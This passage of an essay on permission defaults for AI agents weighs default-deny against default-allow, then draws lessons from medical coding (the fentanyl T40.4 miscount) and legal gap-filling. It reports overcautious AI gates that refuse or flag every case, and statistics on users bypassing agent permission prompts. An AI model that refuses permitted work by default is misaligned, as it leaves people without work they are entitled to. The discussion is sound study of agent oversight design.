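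Yu and colleagues tested a cautious fallback that raised the estimated chance of error to at least one half whenever a case differed too much from past data. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, it flagged every case for review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

If p is one half in the permission model, refusing is better than allowing whenever H exceeds B, and even the 11% reviewer is worth consulting only when H is below about 8. A company that treats every novel action as a coin toss has therefore more or less chosen default-deny. That could be reasonable for a week while somebody examines a new tool, but one half is far too high as a permanent estimate for most tools a company would install.

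The model treats each action as a one-off, so it leaves out Saltzer and Schroeder's point about noticing mistakes. Suppose hand_over has a 1% chance of doing harm of 20 each time it runs, and the agent will try to use it often. Allowing it loses 0.20 per use on average until somebody notices the harm. Refusing it loses 0.99 once, if the first refusal prompts somebody to examine the tool and write the right rule. Allowing is better for a single use, but by the fifth use its expected losses total 1.00, so refusing is better from then on. If nobody reads the refusals, the company loses 0.99 every time and refusing no longer has this advantage.

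### The case against refusing

Default-allow has a precedent in the legal maxim that what is not forbidden is allowed. For agents, the usual argument is practical. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch an ordinary web page. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode deliver about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. This comparison does not isolate the effect of fewer prompts, because users who chose auto mode may have differed from those who did not.

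A cautious gate can also go wrong by refusing or questioning everything. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a gate for household and factory robots that executes an instruction, asks about it or refuses it. Derner set a penalty of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, and asking about an unsafe one carries a penalty of 2, these values imply that the robot should execute instructions that are more than about 95% likely to be clear, refuse those that are less than 40% likely to be clear, and ask about the rest.

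The full gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. Derner also tried a simpler gate, which estimated probabilities only by asking a language model the same question ten times and counting the answers. With two of the six model configurations, this gate never executed a clear instruction. The ten answers were often unanimous, so the counts could not distinguish nearly certain cases from merely likely ones, and a high threshold then ruled out every case. A permission system with similarly crude estimates could become default-deny without anyone intending it.

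A permission system that always refuses when in doubt can do serious harm. Suppose Maria's company will delete her account tonight, along with every file the account owns. If the system refuses to transfer the budget folder, the company loses the budget. Raising B accounts for this in the model. With H = 100 and B = 1, refusing is better than allowing once p passes about 1%, but with B = 20 the threshold is 17%. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a disease they only suspect. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

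The best-supported objection to refusing by default is that people turn strict protection off. Saltzer warned in 1974 that if one administrator has to make too many decisions, users adopt habits that bypass the administrator. Anthropic's August 2026 article shows that Claude Code users often bypass its permission prompts. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python script can do nearly anything the user can. The article also reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

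Like a miscategorized action, a command that matches one of these broad rules never reaches the default, so even the strictest default might apply to almost no commands.

Anthropic published these figures while arguing for auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that the old prompts did not work. The security company UpGuard (2026) found the same habit at lower rates in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. Of these files, 14.5% allowed any Python script, 22.2% allowed any use of the command that deletes files, and only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding something. The rates may be lower because UpGuard counted files while Anthropic counted users, and one user can have many files, most of them without a broad rule. UpGuard also collected its files at least five months earlier, and Anthropic says the share of users with such rules has been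 growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues saw similar behavior at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python".

New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose as they gained experience, according to an earlier Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This may partly reflect well-founded trust, since the agents were also improving.

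The cost model can account for users who respond to default-deny by disabling every check. If they do this in a share s of sessions, the average cost of default-deny is (1 − s)(1 − p)B + spH. At H = 1,000, refusing had the lowest average cost in the table, 0.99, but that rises to 3.24 if users disable the checks in a quarter of sessions. Review by the 11% reviewer has an average cost of 1.15, so it becomes the better default once users disable the checks in about 2% of sessions, assuming review doesn't lead them to do the same. Review by the 86% reviewer becomes the better default only at about 85% of sessions, because that reviewer misses so much.

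The value of s under default-deny is uncertain, because Anthropic's 25% comes from a product that usually asked before acting rather than refusing. If the default were to refuse outright, users might disable it even more often, or they might be unable to disable it at all because the company had locked the setting. Locking it would keep the checks on but would not reduce the work lost to refusals, and some users would probably move to a tool that the company doesn't control.

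### Different defaults for different effects

A company can use different defaults for different actions. In the worked example, the best choice changed with H, so a system that can roughly estimate how much damage an action could do can allow minor actions by default and deny or review serious ones. The three tiers in Claude Code's auto mode already work partly this way. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent whose built-in tools run freely if they cannot affect anything outside the agent's own environment. Every call to a tool that can reach beyond that environment needs the user's consent by default.

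The default can also be milder than a refusal. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes giving an agent a risk budget and substituting a safer action when a request would exceed it. For example, a request to change data becomes a dry run that shows what would change. Substitution lowers B because the agent still gets something useful from a blocked request. In one version, the system instead refers destructive actions, large payments and commitments to outsiders to a person.

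Users seem to draw similar lines. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access but stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. If the defaults follow these lines, people may have less reason to turn them off, although the study did not test that.

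A default that depends on an action's effects requires knowing only the worst the action could do. This is often easier to establish than its exact effects, which may be unknown if nobody foresaw the action. A command in a sandbox with no network access and a fresh backup of the files can't do much lasting damage, whatever it is. Unknown effects are a real problem for an unlabeled tool such as hand_over, but it runs outside any sandbox and with Maria's access to shared folders, so the company can put it in the strict group without knowing exactly what it does. If the company can't establish a limit on the damage, it should assume a high H.

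The strict group still needs its own rule, and "ask the user" may protect less than it appears to. In Yan's study, participants who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 actions that ran despite going beyond the user's request, 133 ran because a participant approved them when asked. For effects that the company could not tolerate even once in several hundred approvals, refusing outright is the better choice under the model, with a named person who can change the rule.

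## What goes wrong when the unforeseen is filed under "other"?

A company has to record unforeseen actions somewhere, whatever default it chooses for them. Many systems use a residual category, defined by exclusion, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". Docker's "unknown" label, for example, covers every call that is neither "safe" nor "destructive". Medicine has used residual categories for much longer, and researchers there have worked out what they hide and measured some of the consequences.

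### How clinical coding works

Clinical coding turns a diagnosis or a cause of death into a code from a fixed list. The main list is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains and many countries adapt. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, for the current edition, the coder may be the doctor who treated the patient, but in many countries it is someone else working from the doctor's notes. The coder searches for the doctor's wording, selects the matching or closest term, and checks that category's notes for exclusions. The index has more than 120,000 clinical terms for about 15,000 categories, so many different descriptions share a code.

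Governments count the codes to see which diseases and injuries are becoming more common, and many health systems also use them to set payments to hospitals. WHO publishes a release every year but changes the main codes, those with four or five characters, only every five years, although it can add a code faster in an emergency, as it did for COVID-19. A new condition can therefore wait years for its own code, and in the meantime coders have to file it under an existing one.

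### The case against "not elsewhere classified"

Cimino's 1998 paper *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* lists a dozen requirements for medical vocabularies, one of which is to reject "not elsewhere classified" terms. He acknowledged that people add these terms because no vocabulary can be complete all the time, but he objected that they can be defined only by exclusion. To know what such a term covers, a reader has to know every other term in the vocabulary. When somebody adds a new term elsewhere, the meaning of the "not elsewhere classified" term changes, even though nobody edited it. Cimino called this "semantic drift" and warned that it makes old records hard to interpret.

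The same thing can happen in a permission log. Suppose Maria's company sorts its agents' actions into "read", "write", "delete", "send" and "other". In January the log shows 300 "other" actions, of which 120 were changes of ownership. In February the company adds a "transfer" category, and in March the log shows 180 "other" actions. Someone comparing January with March might conclude that the agents had become more predictable, even though they did the same things in both months.

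Drift is worse when a rule depends on the "other" category. If Maria tells the system in January to always allow "other" actions, she approves whatever the list of categories leaves out at that time. Her approval then narrows whenever a category is added and widens whenever a new tool fits no category, so by summer it may cover tools that did not exist when she gave it.

Cimino also argued that a code should never change its meaning. One of his examples is "non-A-non-B hepatitis", a diagnosis defined by exclusion, which doctors used when a patient's hepatitis was neither of the two known types. Hepatitis C was discovered later, but a patient who received the old diagnosis in 1980 did not necessarily have it. The old code therefore should not be renamed and has to stay in the vocabulary with its old meaning, even if nobody uses it for new patients. Similarly, Maria's company should not relabel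 its January "other" actions as transfers unless the log shows what each one did. It should also record which version of the category list was in force, so that later readers can tell what "other" excluded.

SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for patient records, follows Cimino's advice. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, part of a guide based on the January 2026 rules for its editors, bans "not elsewhere classified" codes because the meaning of such a code narrows as editors add more specific codes.

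### Why statisticians need a residual category

People who compile statistics have good reason to disagree. A country's table of causes of death has to include every death and count each one only once. Chute and Çelik (2022), in *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*, describe these as the two requirements of a statistical classification: its categories must be exhaustive and mutually exclusive.

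ICD-11 deals with the conflict with two layers. The lower layer, called the Foundation, is a network of about 70,000 concepts and has no residual categories. A concept can belong to several groups at once, so stomach cancer comes under both cancers and digestive diseases. WHO derives lists from the Foundation for particular purposes, such as national statistics or primary care. Each concept has only one place in a list, and software adds residual categories at every level, except where the list's authors have marked them as senseless. Chute and Çelik explain that a residual category has a meaning only within one list, so it exists only there.

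The software adds residual categories in pairs. For example, Find-A-Code's *6C45 Disorders due to use of cocaine* lists eight specific categories, such as cocaine dependence and cocaine withdrawal, followed by two residual ones. "Other specified disorders due to use of cocaine" is for a disorder that the doctor named but the list lacks, and "disorders due to use of cocaine, unspecified" is for a record that does not name the disorder.

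A permission system could use two layers as well. It must decide on every call, so its rules have to cover every case, and the default rule ensures that they do. Its log can be more like the Foundation. The entry for hand_over could state that the call gave a folder to a colleague and link it to both "write" and "send". If a manager wants a chart that shows every action once, software can assign each entry to one category, with "other" for the remainder, without changing the log.

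Simply removing "other" would make things worse, because people would then file unusual cases under something familiar. *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong* (Peppin, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey by Wexelman of 531 resident physicians in New York City. Of the respondents, 48.6% admitted to knowingly putting an inaccurate cause on a death certificate, and 76.8% of those said they had done so because the system would not accept the correct cause. If the software rejected their first answer, 64.6% of respondents said they would enter cardiovascular disease, reasoning that everyone dies of cardiac arrest.

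The survey covered one city and relied on doctors' own accounts, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the same pressure would exist in any system that accepts only listed answers. A reviewer who has to file hand_over under "read", "write", "delete" or "send" will probably pick "write". The action is then misfiled, whereas somebody might have noticed it if it had been left unclassified.

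### "Nobody checked" and "nothing fits"

Brain tumor specialists distinguish between two reasons for leaving a case unclassified. *cIMPACT-NOW* (Louis, Ellison and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the advice of an international consortium that recommends changes to WHO's tumor classification between editions. Under this advice, "not otherwise specified" (NOS) means that the information needed for a specific diagnosis is missing, because the laboratory did not run the necessary tests or because they failed. "Not elsewhere classified" (NEC) means that the tests succeeded but the results match no diagnosis in the classification, for example because the findings contradict one another or because WHO has not yet listed that kind of tumor.

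One of their examples concerns oligodendroglioma, a tumor that pathologists identify by a mutation in an IDH gene together with the loss of two chromosome arms, 1p and 19q. If a tumor looks like an oligodendroglioma under the microscope and has the mutation, but nobody has tested the chromosomes, the diagnosis is "Oligodendroglioma, NOS". If the test shows that 1p is missing but 19q is still there, the pathologist could write "Diffuse glioma, IDH-mutant with 1p loss/19q retention, NEC". A doctor can then tell from the label whether another test might settle the diagnosis (NOS) or the standard tests have already failed to settle it (NEC).

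The second label also avoids most of Cimino's objection because it includes a description of the tumor, which remains correct even if WHO later changes its list and the letters "NEC" become wrong. Louis and colleagues recommend layered reports, which include all the microscopic and genetic findings along with the diagnosis, so a later reader can reclassify the tumor.

Louis and colleagues also give the example of certain fast-growing tumors with a mutation known as H3 G34. In 2019, WHO had no entry for these tumors, so pathologists could describe them and add "NEC" (not elsewhere classified). Louis and colleagues noted that the label would no longer be appropriate if WHO added the tumors to its list. The next edition did add them and also adopted the two labels, according to *The 2021 World Health Organization Central Nervous System Tumor Classification* (Gue and Lakhani, 2024).

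A permission system's log should distinguish actions nobody understands yet from actions that are understood but fit no category. If an agent calls a tool named "process_item" that has no description, the entry should be "unknown", because nobody has established what the tool does. If it calls hand_over, which is documented as giving a folder to another person, and the company has no category for that, the entry should be "none fits". XACML makes a similar distinction between Indeterminate and NotApplicable, though some of its combining algorithms then discard it.

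Somebody has to ask the supplier about process_item or try it on a test account, whereas hand_over requires somebody to decide what the rule should be. If the company files both under "other" and the weekly count rises from 50 to 200, nobody can tell whether a supplier has stopped describing its tools or the agents have begun a new kind of work. An unknown action may also turn out to be one the company already forbids, which is a reason to investigate it before discussing new categories.

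A pathologist may write "NEC" (not elsewhere classified) only after the tests have succeeded, but a language model that sorts tool calls can output "none fits" without checking anything. Yan's tests showed that the model's stated confidence is a poor guide. The log should therefore record the checks behind each label, such as whether the system read the tool's documentation, examined the arguments or tried the call in a sandbox.

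### How fentanyl disappeared into a shared code

Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid that doctors prescribe for severe pain and illegal laboratories also make. ICD-10, the edition of the International Classification of Diseases that American statisticians use for deaths, has only six codes for opioid poisoning. One of them, T40.4, covers "other synthetic narcotics", meaning synthetic opioids except methadone. Fentanyl shares this code with tramadol, buprenorphine and several other medicines.

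The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to count a death as a prescription-opioid death if it had any of three codes: the code for methadone, the code for natural and semi-synthetic opioids such as morphine and oxycodone, or T40.4, the code for other synthetic opioids. This was reasonable while most of the drugs under T40.4 came from pharmacies. From 2013, illegally made fentanyl spread quickly. Coders had no other code for it, so they used T40.4, and the CDC counted these deaths as prescription-opioid deaths.

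In 2018, CDC analysts published a revised method that leaves out T40.4. Peppin and colleagues reproduce the analysts' figures, from which the last column here follows:

| Year | Deaths with code T40.4 | Prescription-opioid deaths, original method | Prescription-opioid deaths, revised method | T40.4 deaths as a share of the original count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2,628 | 16,007 | 14,240 | 16% |
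| 2013 | 3,105 | 16,235 | 14,145 | 19% |
| 2014 | 5,544 | 18,893 | 14,838 | 29% |
| 2015 | 9,580 | 22,598 | 15,281 | 42% |
| 2016 | 19,413 | 32,445 | 17,087 | 60% |

Prescription-opioid deaths doubled between 2013 and 2016 under the original method but rose by 21% under the revised one. CDC's *Opioid Data Analysis and Resources* reports about 89 deaths a day in 2016 under the original method and 47 under the revised one. The revision removed 15,358 deaths from the 2016 count, fewer than the 19,413 with code T40.4, because some of those people had also taken an opioid that the revised method still counts. *Overdose, opioid treatment admissions and prescription opioid pain reliever relationships* (2022) reports that the revision removed 48,000 deaths, or 19.5%, from the total for 1999 to 2016. More than half of that reduction came from the last three years.

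CDC acknowledges that the revised figure is also wrong. It is probably too low, because it leaves out deaths from prescribed fentanyl, tramadol and the other medicines under T40.4. The correct number for these certificates should be between 17,087 and 32,445, but nobody can determine it from the codes, which do not record where the fentanyl came from.

No single correction would suit the whole country either. In *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose*, Slavova, Delcher and colleagues (2019) report that among 2016 deaths with any of the three codes, the share with T40.4 was below 20% in Nevada and Utah and above 80% in New Hampshire and Massachusetts. Leaving out T40.4 probably removes mostly deaths from illegal fentanyl in Massachusetts but may remove many deaths from prescribed drugs in Utah. In a company, "other" might similarly consist of harmless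 searches in one department and transfers of ownership in another.

Peppin and colleagues blame CDC for ignoring clear signals. Pharmacies dispensed 13.2% less fentanyl in 2016 than in 2013, while deaths with code T40.4 rose more than sixfold. CDC had also published a report in 2008 on more than a thousand deaths from illegally made fentanyl between 2005 and 2007. CDC did begin to analyze synthetic opioids separately, starting with data from 2014, the first year with a large jump. But the journal article explaining the revised count did not appear until 2018, and Peppin and colleagues argue that Congress and the White House relied on the inflated figures in the meantime.

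They describe the problem as miscoding, but the coders put fentanyl in the category the list specified. In the terms used for permission systems, the illegal fentanyl was misfiled rather than unclassified. The mistake was in CDC's method, which treated a code that meant "other synthetic opioid" as if it meant "prescribed", as had been roughly true of the category's earlier contents.

### What the new codes revealed

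American hospitals use a more detailed version of the list, called ICD-10-CM, which the government can change on its own. Until October 1, 2020, it also had no separate code for fentanyl poisoning. Three codes then replaced the shared one: one for fentanyl and its chemical relatives, one for tramadol, and one for other synthetic narcotics.

Casillas, Scholl and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of trends and usage of ICD-10-CM discharge diagnosis codes for poisonings*, compared the year before the change with the year after. They counted monthly visits to emergency departments that had reported consistently to a national monitoring system throughout. These departments were in 33 states and Washington, DC, and made up about a third of the country's total.

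The researchers found 9,787 visits under the old code in the first year and 13,551 under one or more of the new codes in the second. Fentanyl accounted for 76% of the visits under the new codes, tramadol for 14% and the remaining drugs for 11%. These shares overlap slightly because some patients received more than one code.

The old code had also hidden how fast fentanyl was spreading, because it combined fentanyl visits with visits for drugs whose numbers were stable. In the second year, visits for all synthetic opioids rose by an average of 4.8% a month. Fentanyl visits rose by 6.1% a month, while visits for tramadol and the remaining drugs did not change significantly. Over the eleven months from October to September, these rates compound to increases of about 67% for the whole group and 92% for fentanyl.

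Among people aged 15 to 24, fentanyl visits rose by 5.3% a month while tramadol visits fell by 5.1%, so the two trends would have partly canceled out under the old code. Visits by women did not increase significantly in the first year, but in the second, their fentanyl visits rose by 5.1% a month. Those visits may already have been rising in the first year, but the old code makes it impossible to check.

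Casillas and colleagues warn that the participating departments may not be typical. A more serious problem is that emergency departments do not test consistently for fentanyl. Staff often rely on symptoms or on what patients and bystanders say, and a patient may not know that a pill contained fentanyl. A precise code is of limited use if staff have to guess when they enter it. In tumor classification, such cases would be classified as "not otherwise specified".

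The new codes also don't fix the problem with the death counts. They separate fentanyl from tramadol but, as Peppin and colleagues point out, not illegal fentanyl from prescribed fentanyl. A company can make the same mistake if it divides "other" into finer categories without first asking what it needs to know. For example, sorting unforeseen actions by supplier would not show which ones the user had requested.

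### Keep the original description

Death certificates contain text as well as codes, and the text keeps some of the detail that the codes lose. According to Slavova and colleagues, the National Center for Health Statistics and the Food and Drug Administration built a tool that searches that text for drug names. Researchers can use it to count deaths from individual drugs such as oxycodone or fentanyl, including deaths that coders classified years earlier.

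This works only if the certificate contains the relevant fact. About 20% of overdose certificates in the years Slavova and colleagues discuss named no drug. Even a certificate that names fentanyl usually doesn't show whether a doctor prescribed it. The CDC has therefore paid states to collect more information about each overdose, including toxicology results, evidence from the scene and how the person took the drug.

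Besides the category and the decision, a permission log should likewise store each call's tool name and arguments, the tool's description and labels at the time, the user's request, and the rule or default that decided the case. These additional fields are close to the inputs in *Agentao*'s formula. If the company later adds a "transfer" category, it can apply the new rule to last year's calls and see which it would have stopped. The company would need the arguments to distinguish a transfer to Tom from a transfer to a stranger.

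Such a log may include salaries, passwords or private messages from the arguments of calls, so the company has to limit who can read it and how long each entry is kept. A reasonable compromise is to keep full entries only for calls that matched no category and for a random sample of the rest, some of which will have been misfiled.

### How to read the size of the residual category

Judging by the fentanyl figures, a simple alarm can work. From 2000 to 2013, deaths with code T40.4 made up 15% to 20% of the original count of prescription-opioid deaths each year. In 2014 they made up 29%. An alarm set at 25% would have first gone off on the 2014 data, when the original method counted about 4,000 more deaths than the revised one. By 2016 the difference was more than 15,000.

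But the same alarm would have missed the outbreak of 2005 to 2007, because the T40.4 share peaked at just under 20% in 2006, hardly above its level in other years. A harmful action can make up a small part of a residual category without noticeably changing its size. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the entries, and the sample has to be large if harm is rare. If a reviewer reads 50 random entries and finds nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 clean entries to show that the rate is probably below 1%.

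A shrinking residual category can also mislead. In South Carolina, the reported death rate from prescription opioids rose from 4.7 per 100,000 people in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. Slavova and colleagues attribute most of the increase to more complete death certificates. In January 2014 the state began collecting specific drug names for all deaths, and the share of overdose certificates that named a drug rose from 57.7% to 94.4%. If the mix of unnamed drugs had matched that of the named ones, this change alone would have raised the rate to about 7.7.

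Some researchers estimate how many of the unnamed cases involved opioids. One method, which Slavova and colleagues attribute to Buchanich and colleagues, assumes that opioids were involved in the same share of unnamed cases as of named ones. Suppose 800 death certificates name a drug, 480 of those list an opioid, and another 200 certificates name no drug. The method adds 60% of the 200, or 120 deaths, for a total of 600. By this method, US statistics may have missed about 70,000 accidental opioid deaths between 1999 and 2015. Slavova and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable but hard to verify.

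It would be less reasonable for an agent's actions, since a tool without a description may well be riskier than a documented one. A company can also investigate a sample of the unknown calls while the tools still exist, which a statistician looking at a fifteen-year-old certificate cannot do.

*Trends and Geographic Patterns in Drug and Synthetic Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Mattson, Tanz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of overdose certificates without a specific drug had since fallen to 6.3% by 2019. This decline is good news, because certifiers are supplying facts that used to be missing. A similar decline in a permission log could mean that somebody has examined the unknown tools, or that users have written broad "allow" rules that match new actions before they reach "other". To tell which, the company has to check whether the calls that used to go into "other" now have specific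 categories or match a broad rule.

### Coding comes after the event

A disease in an ICD record has already happened, a point *Development of the International Classification of Diseases Ontology (ICDO)* (Wan, Song and colleagues, 2021) makes in explaining how to represent it in a database. So a coder who chooses the wrong category does not change what made the patient ill. But a permission system chooses before the action runs, and its choice can decide whether Maria still owns her folder.

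Coders therefore have two advantages. They can correct a count later, as CDC did in 2018, although the correction does not undo any policy based on the old figure. They can also wait, since statisticians typically use a provisional code, R99, while the cause of a death is under investigation. A permission system can hold a call while somebody investigates, but the agent's work stops in the meantime, and a user who needs the folder transferred today may not be able to wait that long.

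A permission system also has to predict an action's effect, often from little more than a name and some arguments, whereas a pathologist examines a tumor that already exists. The system may be able to test the action in a sandbox first, but not if it uses a tool such as hand_over that acts on somebody else's computers.

The medical lessons therefore apply most directly to the log, which the company reads after the event. A good log can improve the rule for later ownership transfers, but the system has to decide the first one with the rules it already has.

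## How does law decide a case that none of its categories foresaw?

A statistician can correct a code years later, but a judge or a customs officer has to decide the case at hand even if no category fits it. Over centuries, legal systems have developed several answers to what officials should do then, partly because the answers protect different people.

### No vehicles in the park

The best-known example is an imaginary rule banning vehicles from a park. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced it in 1958 and returned to it in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, an airplane or roller skates, which share some features with a car and lack others. Hart called this property of general words "open texture". Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but cannot remove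 it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

Hart gave two reasons why nobody can draft a rule that settles every case in advance. Drafters don't know all the combinations of circumstances that will arise, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they haven't imagined. A town that bans cars from its park has chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers. But if nobody thought of electric toy cars, the town hasn't decided whether quiet also matters more than a child's pleasure in driving one. Somebody has to make that choice when the first toy car arrives.

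Maria's company is in the same position. It let the agent write to files freely because fast editing was worth an occasional bad edit. You can't tell from studying the word "write" how the company wanted changes to file ownership to be handled.

An official could define "vehicle" once, say as anything with wheels and a motor, and apply the definition mechanically. Hart warned that this achieves predictability by settling future cases "in the dark". He thought fixed rules work best where one feature of an act outweighs nearly everything else about it. His example is killing, because its exceptions are few and easy to describe. By the same reasoning, a company can flatly forbid its agents to send passwords to strangers, but whether an agent may transfer a folder depends on many more circumstances.

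The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that words alone do not settle even the clear cases. Schauer (2008) retells his counterexample in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. A group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the park should exclude it. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for.

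In a permission system, the truck would be a misfiled action. Google Drive also misfiles a change of owner when it handles it as a "write", but there the wording permits too much instead of forbidding too much. A fallback rule can help only after somebody asks Fuller's question and notices the bad answer.

An official who notices that no category fits an act has at least four options: permit it, refuse it, apply the nearest category, or apply the strictest one.

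### Permit what no law forbids

Criminal courts may punish only what the law had already forbidden, a rule lawyers call the principle of legality. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) applied it to an airplane, and Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took his park example from this case. McBoyle had received three years in prison and a $2,000 fine under a 1919 law on stolen motor vehicles for transporting an airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen. The law defined motor vehicles to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails".

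Taken literally, that could include an airplane. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reversed the conviction anyway, because in everyday speech "vehicle" suggests something that moves on land. Airplanes were well known in 1919, but nobody had mentioned them in the congressional reports or debates on the law.

Holmes thought it reasonable for the law to give fair warning, in words that ordinary people understand, of what it will punish, even though criminals seldom study a statute before they steal. A court should therefore not extend a criminal law because the same policy seems to apply, or because the legislature would probably have used broader words if it had thought of the case. Criminal courts reject both arguments, though someone filling a gap in a permission system would naturally use them.

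A gap in criminal law can leave even costly damage unpunished. In May 2000, the "ILOVEYOU" computer virus spread around the world and caused damage estimated at up to $10 billion, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. Investigators in the Philippines soon had a suspect, but the country had no law specifically against computer crimes. They tried a 1998 law on the fraudulent use of credit cards, account numbers and passwords, because the virus tried to collect passwords. The Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules* reports that the chief state counsel refused to extend that law, which did not mention hacking, because he reasoned that a hacker intends to destroy files rather than to defraud. The president signed a law on computer hacking in June, but it could not apply to a virus released in May. Prosecutors dropped every charge,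 including one of theft for which they lacked evidence.

The Philippines closed the gap within two months, so few others could have used it. The principle does more harm when people look for gaps deliberately, as makers of new drugs do when they alter a banned molecule so that no law lists it.

Declining to punish someone also differs from allowing an action. The virus had already done its damage when the chief state counsel read the 1998 law, so a broader reading would have changed only what happened to the suspect. A default-allow permission system handles an action its categories don't cover before the action happens, so its decision determines whether the damage occurs.

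### Refuse what no law authorizes

The opposite rule applies to public bodies, which may do only what the law empowers them to do. English lawyers call any other act *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers".

Interest rate swaps, which came into use in the early 1980s, tested this rule in England. In a typical swap, one party pays a fixed rate of interest on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. According to the House of Lords in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), local councils soon began making swaps, and people assumed they had the power to do so. Swaps appealed to councils partly because a council could receive money up front without coming under the controls on its finances.

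No statute gave councils an express power to enter into swaps. When interest rates rose, one London council began to lose heavily on them, and its auditor asked the courts to declare the contracts void. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, agreed in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* (1991). It held that swaps were neither part of a council's functions nor ancillary to them.

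The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) decided whether a president could use an old power in a new way. A 1977 law uses nine verbs to describe what the president may do in certain foreign emergencies, and one of them is to "regulate" imports. In 2025, President Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under it. The Court ruled six to three that the law does not authorize tariffs. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax, and Congress had granted tariff powers explicitly in other laws.

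The government had argued that a president who may ban imports must also be allowed the milder step of taxing them. The Court answered that tariffs differ in kind because they raise revenue. Similarly, in a permission system, an agent's permission to delete a folder is poor evidence that it may give the folder away. Giving the folder away may seem milder because it destroys nothing, but unlike deletion, it puts somebody else in control of the contents.

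The justices disagreed about whether a drastic action needs clearer permission than an ordinary one. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that three of the six in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims an extraordinary power. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to rule against the tariffs. The dissenters considered tariffs a traditional way of regulating imports and found the authorization clear. The cost model is a separate reason for a permission system to require clearer permission for more harmful actions.

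Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing only for himself, gave the fullest argument for reading delegated powers strictly. People who delegate a power cannot foresee everything, so they often use broad words, which the recipient then has a reason to exploit. Reading those words strictly protects the person who delegated. He added that Congress has great difficulty taking a power back, because the president can veto the attempt, while a private employer can simply withdraw an agent's authority. Maria's company could do that in a minute, which weakens the argument here, but doing so would not recover a folder the agent had already given away.

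Both rulings came after the actions had begun, whereas a permission system refuses an action before it happens. The councils had been making swaps for years before the Lords ruled, and the tariffs stayed in force while the case went through the courts.

### Use the nearest category

A customs officer cannot refuse to classify a product, because the duty depends on its code. More than 200 economies and customs unions use the Harmonized System, a list of goods maintained by the World Customs Organization. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Guide to tariff classification for Canadian imports* sets out the system's six general rules.

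Under rule 1, the officer goes by the wording of the headings and their notes, and rule 2 extends the headings to unfinished goods and mixtures. If two or more headings fit, the officer uses rule 3 and chooses the most specific one. If that doesn't settle it, the officer chooses the heading that matches the product's essential character, and if that fails too, the one that comes last in numerical order. The Canadian agency gives the example of a plush pillow shaped like a horse, which could be bedding (heading 94.04) or a stuffed toy (95.03). It counts as a toy because 95.03 comes later. This tie-break is arbitrary, but any two officers who reach it will choose the same heading.

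Rule 4 covers goods that the first three rules cannot place. It puts them under the heading for the goods to which they are "most akin". This suits customs work because every product gets a heading and similar products should be charged similar duties. A mistake usually costs somebody money, which can often be repaid once the mistake is corrected.

Smiszek, who examined how customs authorities and courts have used rule 4, breaks it into three steps. The classifier first looks for similar products without consulting the list of headings, then chooses the closest match, and finally finds the heading for that match. In 1990, US customs used the rule for an Australian "chum", a bait used to attract fish. It chose the heading for fishing tackle, though it admitted that the heading seemed to cover only artificial bait.

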